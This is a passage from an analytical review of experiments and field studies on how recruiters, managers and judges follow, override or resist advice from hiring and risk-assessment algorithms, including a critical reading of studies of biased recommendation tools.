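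Unlike the other causes, the wish to avoid blame can lead reviewers to defer even when they assess the tool correctly. If Albright is right about Kentucky, a judge may follow official advice they know is weak because it protects them from blame.

### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

Checking a tool's recommendations takes effort, so people have less reason to do it when the tool is better. Dell'Acqua modelled this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and then tested the model on professional recruiters.

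In the model, a recruiter can either follow the tool or make the effort to study the candidate, which always leads to the right decision. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of studying takes away 0.2, so studying is worth 0.8. If the tool is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter follows it and 85% of decisions are right. If the tool is right only 75% of the time, the recruiter studies every candidate and gets them all right. The employer does better with the worse tool, although the recruiter behaves sensibly in both cases. In reality studying doesn't guarantee the right answer, but Dell'Acqua says the basic tension remains without that assumption.

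For the experiment, he hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience through an online platform, at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each assessed 44 applicants for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were right.

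He assigned the recruiters at random to no tool, a tool with 75% accuracy, one with 85% accuracy, or one that reported the right answer. The 85% tool was the best model from an earlier contest among about 400 software engineers, and the 75% tool combined two middling models. The instructions stated how accurate each recruiter's tool was. Recruiters assessed four applicants unaided and eight with the tool, learning after each whether they had been right, and then 32 without feedback. The main results cover those 32 applicants and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

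The table's figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without a tool plus that tool's estimated effect. The score from 1 to 10 also reflects the recruiter's confidence in each decision.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Near-perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
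| Seconds per applicant | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The main result is that recruiters did better with the 75% accurate tool than with the 85% accurate one. This result is based on the 1-to-10 score, where chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. When decisions are counted only as right or wrong, the gap is one percentage point, and chance would produce a gap like that about half the time.

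The result for time is much firmer, but it doesn't match the model. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each applicant as recruiters with no tool, so it's hard to say that the tool made them less attentive. The 75% tool made recruiters slower than they would have been alone, which the model does not predict. They opened about as many sections of each application as the others did, so they apparently spent the extra ten seconds thinking. Perhaps they needed time to settle disagreements with a tool they only half trusted.

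The 75%-accurate tool raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 points among recruiters who described themselves as experienced, 72% of the sample, and by 0.4 points among the less experienced. The near-perfect tool helped the experienced recruiters less, raising their share by 10.9 points against 16.8 for the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people thinking for themselves, which helps with a poor tool and hurts with a perfect one. This is plausible, but the standard errors are large enough that either difference could be due to chance.

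Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the headline result would replicate. He also notes that, besides giving a different percentage, the instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" instead of "well" and making "a few" mistakes instead of "some", so nobody can tell which words had an effect. His main objection is that recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time, instead of 74%, if they had followed it every time.

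The override formula from the previous section gives a rough breakdown of those lost points. In 100 decisions, these recruiters overrode about 26 recommendations, about 18 of them right and 8 wrong. They accepted about 7 of the tool's 15 errors. They therefore lost more than twice as many correct decisions by overriding good recommendations as by accepting bad ones. Dell'Acqua concludes from a separate estimate that recruiters performed worse because they followed the better tool more often, but when performance is measured by whether decisions were right or wrong, that estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

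The experiment shows that people follow a tool more when they know it is better, but it is weak evidence that they follow it too much. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua has been a fellow, presented it in 2026 as foundational research for a period when software carries out whole tasks by itself, although the tools he tested only predicted a maths score.

### When people reject the software's advice

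Recruiters with the near-perfect tool overrode 15% of its recommendations, though they had been told it was right more than 99% of the time. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term in 2015 with a set of experiments that people often cite as proof that humans distrust algorithms in general.

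Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that participants in the 2015 experiments became less willing to choose an algorithm over a human forecaster only after watching it make mistakes. This happened even though the algorithm was more accurate on average, and participants forgave their own mistakes more easily. In the control conditions, participants chose the algorithm more often than they chose themselves.

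Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they call algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound short of the truth, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured weight on advice, which is

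(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 143, hears 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. The average weight was 45% for advice from the algorithm and 30% for advice from people. Results were similar for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The team also asked other researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and they expected aversion to the algorithm.

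Participants' preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of someone else's. It was also weaker among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. The preference also depends on the subject. In earlier studies, people preferred friends to software for advice on books, films and jokes.

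These findings suggest that a bail commissioner, with years of experience and her own judgment at stake, is likely to be averse to the tool. Because of selective labels, she will also see its mistaken recommendations to release more often than its mistaken recommendations of cash bail, so she will probably lose faith in lenient recommendations faster than in strict ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research on judges and find high rates of override and at most modest effects of the tools on decisions, so general deference does not describe American courts well. A new recruiter who has never seen the ranker fail is closer to the participants who guessed weights.

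Algorithm appreciation also differs from automation bias, because people can rely more on an algorithm than on other people without relying on it too much. In the weight-guessing study, participants relied more on the algorithm's advice than on other people's, but the 45% weight they gave it was still too low, because the advice was almost exactly right.

### Why a high agreement rate proves little

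*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes a growing interest in objective measures of reliance. Questionnaires measure trust, which is an attitude, and the flight-simulator students show that trust can be only loosely related to behaviour.

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the recommendation. This rate can be high even when reviewers don't defer to the software. If a judge and a tool are each right in 80% of two-way decisions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 68% of the time even if the judge never sees the tool's recommendation. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time. Judges and tools that work from the same criminal record will tend to make the same errors, which raises agreement further.

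A better method is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the recommendation and again afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2012 review that proposed measuring automation bias by what it called negative consultations, in which a person starts with the right judgment and gives it up for wrong advice. Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer's first decisions are right 70% of the time whether the tool is right or wrong. Suppose also that the reviewer never abandons a decision that the tool supports.

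| | Cases | Reviewer switches to the tool's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, first decision right | 560 | – |
| Tool right, first decision wrong | 240 | 120 |
| Tool wrong, first decision right | 140 | 35 |
| Tool wrong, first decision wrong | 60 | – |

The reviewer followed wrong advice in 35 of 140 cases (25%) and rejected good advice in 120 of 240 (50%). The final decisions matched the tool's advice 77.5% of the time and were right 78.5% of the time. Another reviewer who switched to the tool's answer in 155 of the 240 cases with good advice, and in none of the 140 with wrong advice, would have the same 77.5% agreement rate but would be right 85.5% of the time.

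Contrary to the usual picture, people can miss useful help from software more often than it misleads them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on people answering questions together with a computer, participants missed useful help on 3.9% of opportunities and the computer misled them on 1.7%. The paper also cites a 2025 systematic review in which under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Question answering is very different from bail decisions, and the balance may differ where a mistake can end the reviewer's career.

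The two-step method also has weaknesses. It cannot detect omission errors, because when the tool gives no advice, reviewers have nothing to switch to. Finding those errors requires a comparison with unaided reviewers. The method also makes people commit to an opinion before they see the score, whereas in Dane County the commissioner had the report at the hearing. Finally, it requires knowing which decisions were right. Dell'Acqua had test results for every applicant, but selective labels would hide a commissioner's wrong switches from release to detention.

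## Recruiters given biased recommendations

Dell'Acqua's tools made mistakes, but he did not build them to favour any group of applicants. If a tool does favour a group, the recruiter who makes the final decision might notice and correct it. Two large experiments tested this with tools known to be biased. In the American experiment, people screening résumés mostly went along with the bias. In the European experiment, professionals paid little attention to the tool, and no more to a fair tool than to a discriminatory one.

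### Equal candidates, unequal advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had usable data from 528. The participants chose candidates for 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, with average pay of $110,000 to $135,000 a year. The other eight were low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, that paid $30,000 to $35,000.

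The candidates were fictional and, as far as possible, equally qualified. ChatGPT-4o wrote eight work histories for each occupation, and 40 other people scored how well each one suited the job. The researchers kept the four with the most similar scores, then added names and club memberships that signalled race, such as a position in a Black Student Union. All the candidates had men's names.

In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés. Two belonged to white candidates, two to candidates from one other group (black, Asian or Hispanic), and one to somebody plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read the résumés and had to choose three people to interview. The researchers discarded rounds in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, so in every remaining round one group got two places and the other got one. They measured how often the white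 candidates got two places.

Each participant did four rounds, the first without any advice. In the other three, which came in random order, a simulated AI recommended candidates. The neutral version recommended one candidate from each group, and the severely biased version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and copied the rate at which the models preferred white candidates. A reversed version favoured the other group at the same rate.

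The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and the estimated share of rounds in which participants gave white candidates two of the three places.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: tool | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: tool | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
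| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The paper's best-known result is that people favoured the tool's preferred group up to 90% of the time. This figure comes from severely biased recommendations for high-status jobs. Participants gave two places to white candidates in 90% of rounds when the tool preferred them, and to non-white candidates in 91% when it preferred those. With moderate bias, participants' choices were about as lopsided as the recommendations.

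The 90% is a share of rounds, not of interviews. When the tool severely favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, about 95% of them got an interview, compared with 55% of equally qualified non-white candidates, a parity ratio of about 0.58. With moderate bias the ratio was 0.71, still under the 0.8 threshold. It could not fall below 0.5 in this experiment because the less favoured group always got at least one place, whereas real recruiters can leave a group out altogether.

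Participants showed no reliable racial preference without advice or with neutral advice, but the analysis could have missed a modest one. For low-status jobs, they gave white candidates two places in 41% of rounds without advice and 54% with neutral advice, and the analysis could not distinguish these figures. The round without advice always came first, so practice might explain some of the later change. Using the neutral round as the baseline avoids this problem, and most of the effect of biased advice remains. Of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and either baseline, 13 were statistically significant, and the other three all involved moderate bias.

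### Beliefs about the AI, and a test taken first

Some participants, chosen at random, took an implicit association test before seeing any résumés, and the others took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and names or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when white faces share a key with high-status words than when they share it with low-status words is assumed to associate white people with high status. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

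Participants who took the test first made choices that followed racial stereotypes less. For high-status jobs, their preference for black candidates over white ones was 13 points higher, and their preference for Hispanic candidates was 12.7 points higher. For low-status jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6 points lower. The analysis gives only limited support to Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI. The order of the tasks had an overall effect, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. They also found no significant evidence that taking the test first changed how people responded to the recommendations. It may have shifted choices between groups, whatever the tool advised. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their decisions either.

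After the rounds, about half of the participants rated the quality of the AI's recommendations as good, and about half rated the recommendations as moderately important. Those who rated the recommendations more highly tended to make more biased decisions, but even participants who called them poor were 44.6 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool severely favoured non-white ones.

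Some participants said that the recommendations had not been important to them. When severe bias matched common stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4 points on average. When the bias ran against the stereotypes, their choices moved by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people can discount a bias they recognise. They cite an earlier hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. This explanation is reasonable, but the analysis was exploratory and divided participants into small groups by answers they gave after making their choices.

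### Professionals in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. They chose between real people who had agreed to play the part of applicants.

For the hiring version, the 528 applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got an average of 61 sums right. For the lending version, each received a loan of 100 points, which the experiment tripled, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict both results from an applicant's details. The discriminatory tool used gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score for interview answers. The fair tool left out gender and nationality, and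 was 85% accurate in the hiring task, compared with 91% for the discriminatory tool.

About a third of the professionals had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third had the discriminatory tool. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Applicants in a pair usually differed in gender or nationality, but not both. Those with a tool saw a grade for each detail about an applicant and an overall grade, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses. The instructions warned people with the discriminatory tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair tool that relying on it would not.

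The recruiters earned 4 points for every sum a chosen applicant had got right, minus a 100-point wage that went to the applicant. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, and the recruiters earned about €6 on average.

Even when the tool's overall grades differed by two levels, the largest gap in the experiment, professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. They followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one, although the researchers had predicted they would follow the fair one more.

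The recruiters would have done better by following either tool:

| | No tool | Fair tool | Discriminatory tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums by the applicants the tool recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment. However, the recruiters had little reason to take an interest in the advice. Always following the discriminatory tool would have earned a recruiter about 84 cents more, and always following the fair one about 22 cents more. These gains may also be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. The recruiters' own choices were no better than chance at finding people who could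 add up, which is unsurprising because they had only details such as age and income to go on. Their choices did reflect the preferences they had stated beforehand, so they were not clicking at random.

The tools still changed who got chosen. Without a tool, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans. With the fair tool, the preference for women disappeared. The discriminatory tool, which graded men and Germans higher, made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on women is less clear. According to the conference paper, it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, while the report's detailed analysis describes a reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones. These effects are compatible with such low adherence because the people with the discriminatory tool made more than 5,700 choices in total, enough to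 detect a small effect.

Reviewers in the experiment relied little on the AI, and equally little whether or not it was programmed for fairness. The Joint Research Centre's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024), a page from the unit that ran the experiment, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) instead stressed the equal reliance, so someone who read only that summary could think reviewers approved whatever the software suggested. To safeguard against discrimination, reviewers would have had to follow the discriminatory tool less than the fair one, and the professionals did not.

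### The reasons the professionals gave

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, all volunteers, and seven of them also joined group discussions. The interviewees were generally positive about AI at work, but they were most willing to rely on it for analysing data, less willing to let it guide a decision, and least willing to let it judge qualities such as interview performance. They also said they would more readily accept its help with trivial decisions.

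The recruiters believed they were better than the software at judging individual cases. Several objected that it graded each detail separately, whereas they considered how details such as age and career stage fitted together. The display probably encouraged this objection, since the method that generated the grades simplified a more complex model into separate effects. Some wanted to see the software's reasoning and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. They also lacked feedback on whether their decisions, or the software's, had turned out to be right.

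Participants' reasons for accepting discriminatory advice were more about their employers. They saw themselves as representing the company, and put its interests and instructions ahead of their own view of fairness. One banker asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI systems. If they behave at work as they described, a recruiter could notice that a tool is biased and still follow its advice because doing so seemed to be company policy.

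Thirteen volunteers cannot represent 1,411 people, and their accounts may also be unreliable. In the main experiment, professionals' reports of how much they had relied on the tool were unrelated to how much they had followed it. They also rated the discriminatory tool as no less fair than the fair one, although the instructions stated which one they had.

### How far the results apply to working recruiters

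In both experiments, a reviewer who ignored the tool would have agreed with it about half the time, so the strongest advice moved choices by roughly 40 percentage points in the American experiment and 5 in the European one. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show that professionals resist advice that lay people accept. Wilson's American participants had a time limit and two plain recommendations, while the Europeans had a table of grades and a warning about discrimination. The Americans heard only that the researchers wanted to know whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient, which may have made agreeing with the AI seem normal. Some of the Americans had hiring experience, which did not help to predict their choices, but few are likely to have been full-time recruiters.

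Neither group had much at stake. Wilson's participants received $8.65 whatever they chose, and no real candidates were hired or rejected. They picked the clearly unqualified candidate in 345 of the 2,300 rounds, or 15%. Recruiters who answer to a manager would presumably do so less often. Higher stakes might make recruiters read more carefully, or follow the company's software to avoid blame.

Making the qualified candidates equal is both the main strength and the main limitation of Wilson's experiment. Because they were so similar, differences in merit cannot explain why one group got more interviews. But their similarity also meant that participants could follow the tool without choosing weaker candidates. A participant with four minutes and no good reason to prefer one résumé to another could sensibly use the recommendation to break the tie. The experiment shows what people do with biased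 advice when they have little else to base a decision on, which is likely to be when advice has the most influence.

The effect in practice depends on how often recruiters face such ties. Suppose a company fills 1,000 interview places, each time choosing between one candidate from group A and one from group B. Without a tool, its recruiters would split the places evenly, but its tool always favours A. If 200 of the choices are near-ties, and recruiters follow the tool in 90% of those and ignore it in the other 800 choices, A gets 580 places and B gets 420, a parity ratio of 0.72. If every choice were a near-tie, A would get 900 places and B would get 100. Ties may be common where hundreds of people with similar records apply for the same job, and rarer for specialist posts, but neither experiment measured how often they occur.

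Applicants did differ in quality in the European experiment, but the discriminatory tool gave better advice than the fair one, and professionals who followed it would have earned more. So neither experiment tests a common worry that biased hiring software will pass over the best candidate because of race or gender. Recruiters might catch that more often, since they would see the better résumé. An experiment could check this by varying how strongly the tool favours the weaker candidate and finding the point at which people stop following it.

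The simulated advice also differs from what recruiters see at work. No vendor would knowingly sell a tool that recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, and Wilson and colleagues included severe bias as an extreme case. The moderate version is more realistic, but it is based on three models published in 2023 and 2024, which may not resemble the rankers that employers use now. Participants also had little chance to notice a pattern. Each saw only one severely biased round, and a tool that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. A recruiter who used the same tool for months would have far more evidence of any bias, but might also have stopped checking for it.

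About 80% of employers never reject an applicant without human review, according to a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a résumé website. The paper names the survey as the source of this claim, which the university's announcement leaves out.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a tool's bias, and they call for observation of experienced recruiters. Kaya and Bogers's 2026 study of recruiters at Jobindex contrasts with their result. It found that the recruiters' lists were fairer on gender than the ranker's, and that lists became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated.

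## Recruiters who override or add to recommendations

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues led to no real hires, so it could not show whether employers do better when reviewers depart from a tool's advice. Two large field studies had differing results on this question. At 15 firms that adopted a job test, the managers who most often hired against its advice had workers who left sooner. The Jobindex study's results favoured the recruiters.

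### Managers who hired against a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which they could not name but compare to data entry, call-centre work and marking standardised tests. A company that sells job tests gave them the data. Its test is an online questionnaire that covers applicants' technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and how they would handle situations at work. The company matched earlier applicants' answers with their later performance to find the most predictive questions, and its algorithm rates each new applicant green, yellow or red. Of the applicants studied, 48% were green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers had the colour as well as the résumé and the interview. Their firms encouraged them to take the colour into account but let them hire whom they liked.

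The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed, because turnover is expensive for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Locations started using the test at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that did not. Across nearly 266,000 hires, workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, and the share still there after a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Managers kept their discretion, so these gains reflect the combined effect of the test and the managers' decisions. Firms that buy such a test may also be those with the most to gain from it.

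To find out what the managers' discretion contributed, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow while a green from the same pool goes without a job, or a red while a green or yellow does. A pool is everyone whom one manager was considering at one location in one month. The exception rate is

(Yh × Gu + Rh × (Gu + Yu)) / M,

where Yh and Rh are the yellows and reds hired, Gu and Yu are the greens and yellows not hired, and M is the largest value the top line could take for that pool and that number of hires. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three places, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Three greens are left over, so the top line is 3. If the manager had hired both reds and a yellow, it would have been 19. The exception rate is 3/19, or 16%, although one hire in three was an exception. It is therefore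 a different quantity from the override rate o in the override formula.

The average exception rate was 22%, and it varied a good deal among the 445 managers. When managers at the same location had similar applicants and similar numbers of places to fill, a rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher went with hires staying for about 6% less time. The test also helped less where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average rate, but by about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation above average.

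Managers can have good reasons for making exceptions. A manager may learn in an interview that an applicant rated yellow lives next door and badly wants steady work, which the questionnaire might miss. In the paper's model, managers make more exceptions when they have more private information, which leads to better hires, or when their own preferences or misjudgments pull them further from the firm's interest, which leads to worse hires. Managers who made more exceptions had worse hires, so the researchers conclude that many exceptions came from bias or error, though some may still have been well informed. "Bias" here covers more than discrimination, since a manager who favours applicants with the same hobbies would count as biased.

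This argument works only if managers chose to make the exceptions, and the data record hires but not job offers. A manager who offered the job to a green applicant, was turned down and then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as places, which covered 84% of hires, and the result held. In an average pool of 260 applicants, about 125 would be green and the manager would hire about 49 people, so more than half of the green applicants would have to refuse before the manager had to hire a yellow one.

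Another possibility is that the greens in some pools were unusually weak. It is hard to check this by comparing each exception with the green who was passed over, because of the selective labels problem. But some passed-over applicants were hired by the same firm in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than that red, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, but this difference is too uncertain to mean much. The comparison probably makes the test look slightly better than it is, because it includes only passed-over applicants whom a manager later chose to hire, and those who were never hired may have been weaker.

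Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers, so there is little sign that they accepted shorter stays in return for better work. About a quarter of the hires had a record of output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked, and these data rule out all but a very small advantage.

In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview on the website of the economic consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman says that overrides "may not always add value" and that the pattern varied among managers. The jobs consisted of a single task that people did alone, and the HR managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so the managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A reviewer's private information may be worth more when the work is complex or the reviewer will work with the new employee.

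### Recruiters who checked or skipped a ranked list

The Jobindex study covers 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. The ranker listed 100 candidates for every job. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. To see which candidates the ranker alone would have selected, Kaya and Bogers took as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted for that job.

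The table gives the parity ratio of women to men, averaged over the 27 months. Recruiters first see a short summary of each CV, then open some of the CVs and contact some candidates.

| | Viewed | Opened | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker alone, all jobs | – | – | 0.699 |
| Recruiter skipped the list | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Recruiter checked the list: all candidates | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
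| Recruiter checked the list: candidates from the list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Recruiter checked the list: candidates from later searches | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

Women were under-represented in every row, but less so among the people recruiters contacted than among those they only viewed. Part of the correction came from recruiters passing over relatively more of the men on the list. This raised the ratio to 0.791, still below the 0.813 they reached when they ignored the list. The rest came from their later searches, which produced the most balanced group, at 0.876. Judging by the ratios, only about a quarter of the people contacted in these jobs came from the list.

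It is not clear how they did this, because their screen does not show a candidate's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may want a diverse shortlist, consciously or not. They also think the ranker may have learned to prefer men from the years before September 2021, when recruiters still saw names and photographs. If so, a recruiter who reads a CV closely may give less weight to whatever the ranker associates with men.

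The evidence is weaker for the paper's main claim, that the combination of recruiters and the ranker is "more than the sum of its parts". The text gives the gap between checked and skipped jobs as 0.063, but the ratios in the paper's table, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041. The ratio for the later searches (0.876) does differ from that for the skipped jobs by 0.063, and the paper reports this gap too. It is therefore uncertain whether the significance test reported with the first 0.063 applies to the gap of 0.041.

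The jobs were not randomly assigned either, because recruiters decided for each one whether to check the list, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed. Some occupations have very uneven gender balances. Women account for 88% of the CVs for medical secretaries, and men for 85% of those for plumbing and sheet metal work. The main ratios compare the women and men selected with everyone whose CV was searchable, not just people qualified for the job, so they depend on which jobs are in the sample.

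A small difference in the mix of jobs could produce the whole gap. Suppose the database has equal numbers of women and men, and women make up 20% of the people contacted for building jobs and 80% for nursing jobs, whether or not the recruiter checks the list. If building jobs are 59% of the jobs where recruiters skip the list and 57% of those where they check it, and the rest are nursing jobs, the ratio of women's contact rate to men's is about 0.81 when recruiters skip the list and 0.85 when they check it.

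The ranker's own lists suggest that something like this happened. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.699 over all jobs and 0.710 over the checked ones, which implies roughly 0.68 for the skipped ones. Jobindex did not retrain the model during the study, so this difference of about 0.03 must come from the jobs, and it makes up most of the 0.041 gap. On this rough estimate, recruiters improved on the ranker by about 0.14 when they checked its list and 0.13 when they skipped it. The evidence that recruiters chose more evenly than the ranker is therefore much stronger than the evidence that looking at the list helped them do so.

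A more even choice of candidates does not appear to have reduced the positive replies Jobindex received from them. Jobs with higher parity ratios had very slightly more positive replies, although the relationship was close to zero.

### Screeners overruled by an algorithm

Hoffman's team could observe rejected applicants only if a firm hired them later, and Jobindex could not observe hires at all. An experiment can fill this gap by advancing some applicants whom reviewers would reject. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes one at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get a job offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved the roughly 800 whose predicted chance was 10% or more. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically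 got an interview, while human screeners reviewed the other half as usual. Interviewers did not know which applicants had skipped human screening.

Of every 100 candidates the algorithm approved, the screeners granted interviews to about 50. Granting interviews automatically added about 30 more, whom the screeners would have rejected, mostly for lack of qualifications. The other 20 or so withdrew. Of the extra people interviewed, 37% passed, and about 87% of those who got an offer accepted it. The screeners' rejections therefore meant about 11 fewer offers and 10 fewer hires for every 100 approved candidates.

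Cowgill reports that these candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those both the screeners and the algorithm had chosen. Once hired, they also added and deleted more lines of code. This is a crude measure of productivity, though the company reviews all new code and does not reward people for its length. The algorithm increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

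He also tested whether the screeners knew anything the algorithm had missed. Screeners rated candidates from 1 to 5, and the ratings helped predict who would pass the interview. But they added nothing to the prediction once the algorithm's score was taken into account. The comparison is narrow because it covers only people the algorithm had already approved.

When screeners judged approved candidates without knowing the algorithm's choice, they agreed with it in 60% of cases, leaving out people who withdrew. When they knew the choice, they agreed in 85%. The second figure may overstate their deference, because these candidates already had an interview and disagreeing would have changed nothing. Screeners who could have blocked the interview might have objected more often. The account also seems to conflict with another passage in the paper, which says that the company hid the algorithm's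 role from recruiting staff.

The paper is an unfinished draft, and in November 2023 Cowgill still listed it as a working paper on his CV. It has a placeholder, "X%", where it should compare the candidates only the algorithm chose with those only the screeners chose. That comparison matters most for overrides because it would show whether screeners were right to interview people the algorithm had rejected. The experiment is good evidence that screeners turned down many people who would have passed, but much weaker evidence that the screeners had nothing to contribute.

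### Newer field experiments

Recent field experiments on AI in hiring mostly test whether software gives recruiters better information, and they do not track overrides. The largest, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test. Interviews by the AI led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise. The AI gave no recommendation, so the recruiters had nothing to override.

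*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University in Australia, followed applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did. In field experiments by Mallory Avery, also at Monash, and co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they saw the applicants' AI scores. At Jobindex, by contrast, recruiters corrected the software's imbalance.

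### How the results could fit together

The studies judged reviewers by different outcomes. Hoffman's team judged managers by turnover, which the company behind the job test advertised it as a way to reduce, though it had trained the test to predict performance. Kaya and Bogers used gender balance, which Jobindex had not trained its ranker to achieve; it had trained the ranker on candidates' replies. It was therefore harder for the managers to improve on the test than for the recruiters to improve on the ranker.

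The same overrides could produce both findings. Suppose a tool recommends 60 men and 40 women from a pool with equal numbers of each, and each person recommended would stay 110 days. A manager replaces ten of the men with ten women who have lower scores and would stay 90 days. The parity ratio rises from 0.67 to 1, and the average stay falls from 110 days to 108. These overrides would look like mistakes in a study of turnover and corrections in a study of gender balance. Neither of the actual studies reports both outcomes, so they can't show whether this happened.

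But different outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because the algorithm in Cowgill's experiment found candidates who were both better and more varied. His theory suggests why it might differ from Jobindex's ranker. An algorithm that learns from past decisions can correct a prejudice only if the people who made those decisions were inconsistent. If screeners had rejected every graduate of an obscure college, the records would contain no successful ones, and the algorithm would learn to reject them too. If screeners let a few through who then did well, the algorithm can learn that such graduates are worth interviewing. Cowgill says that his strongest effects came from such candidates, but the section of his draft on this point is empty. The ranker's preference for men could mean that earlier decisions at Jobindex were more consistent, but no one has tested this.

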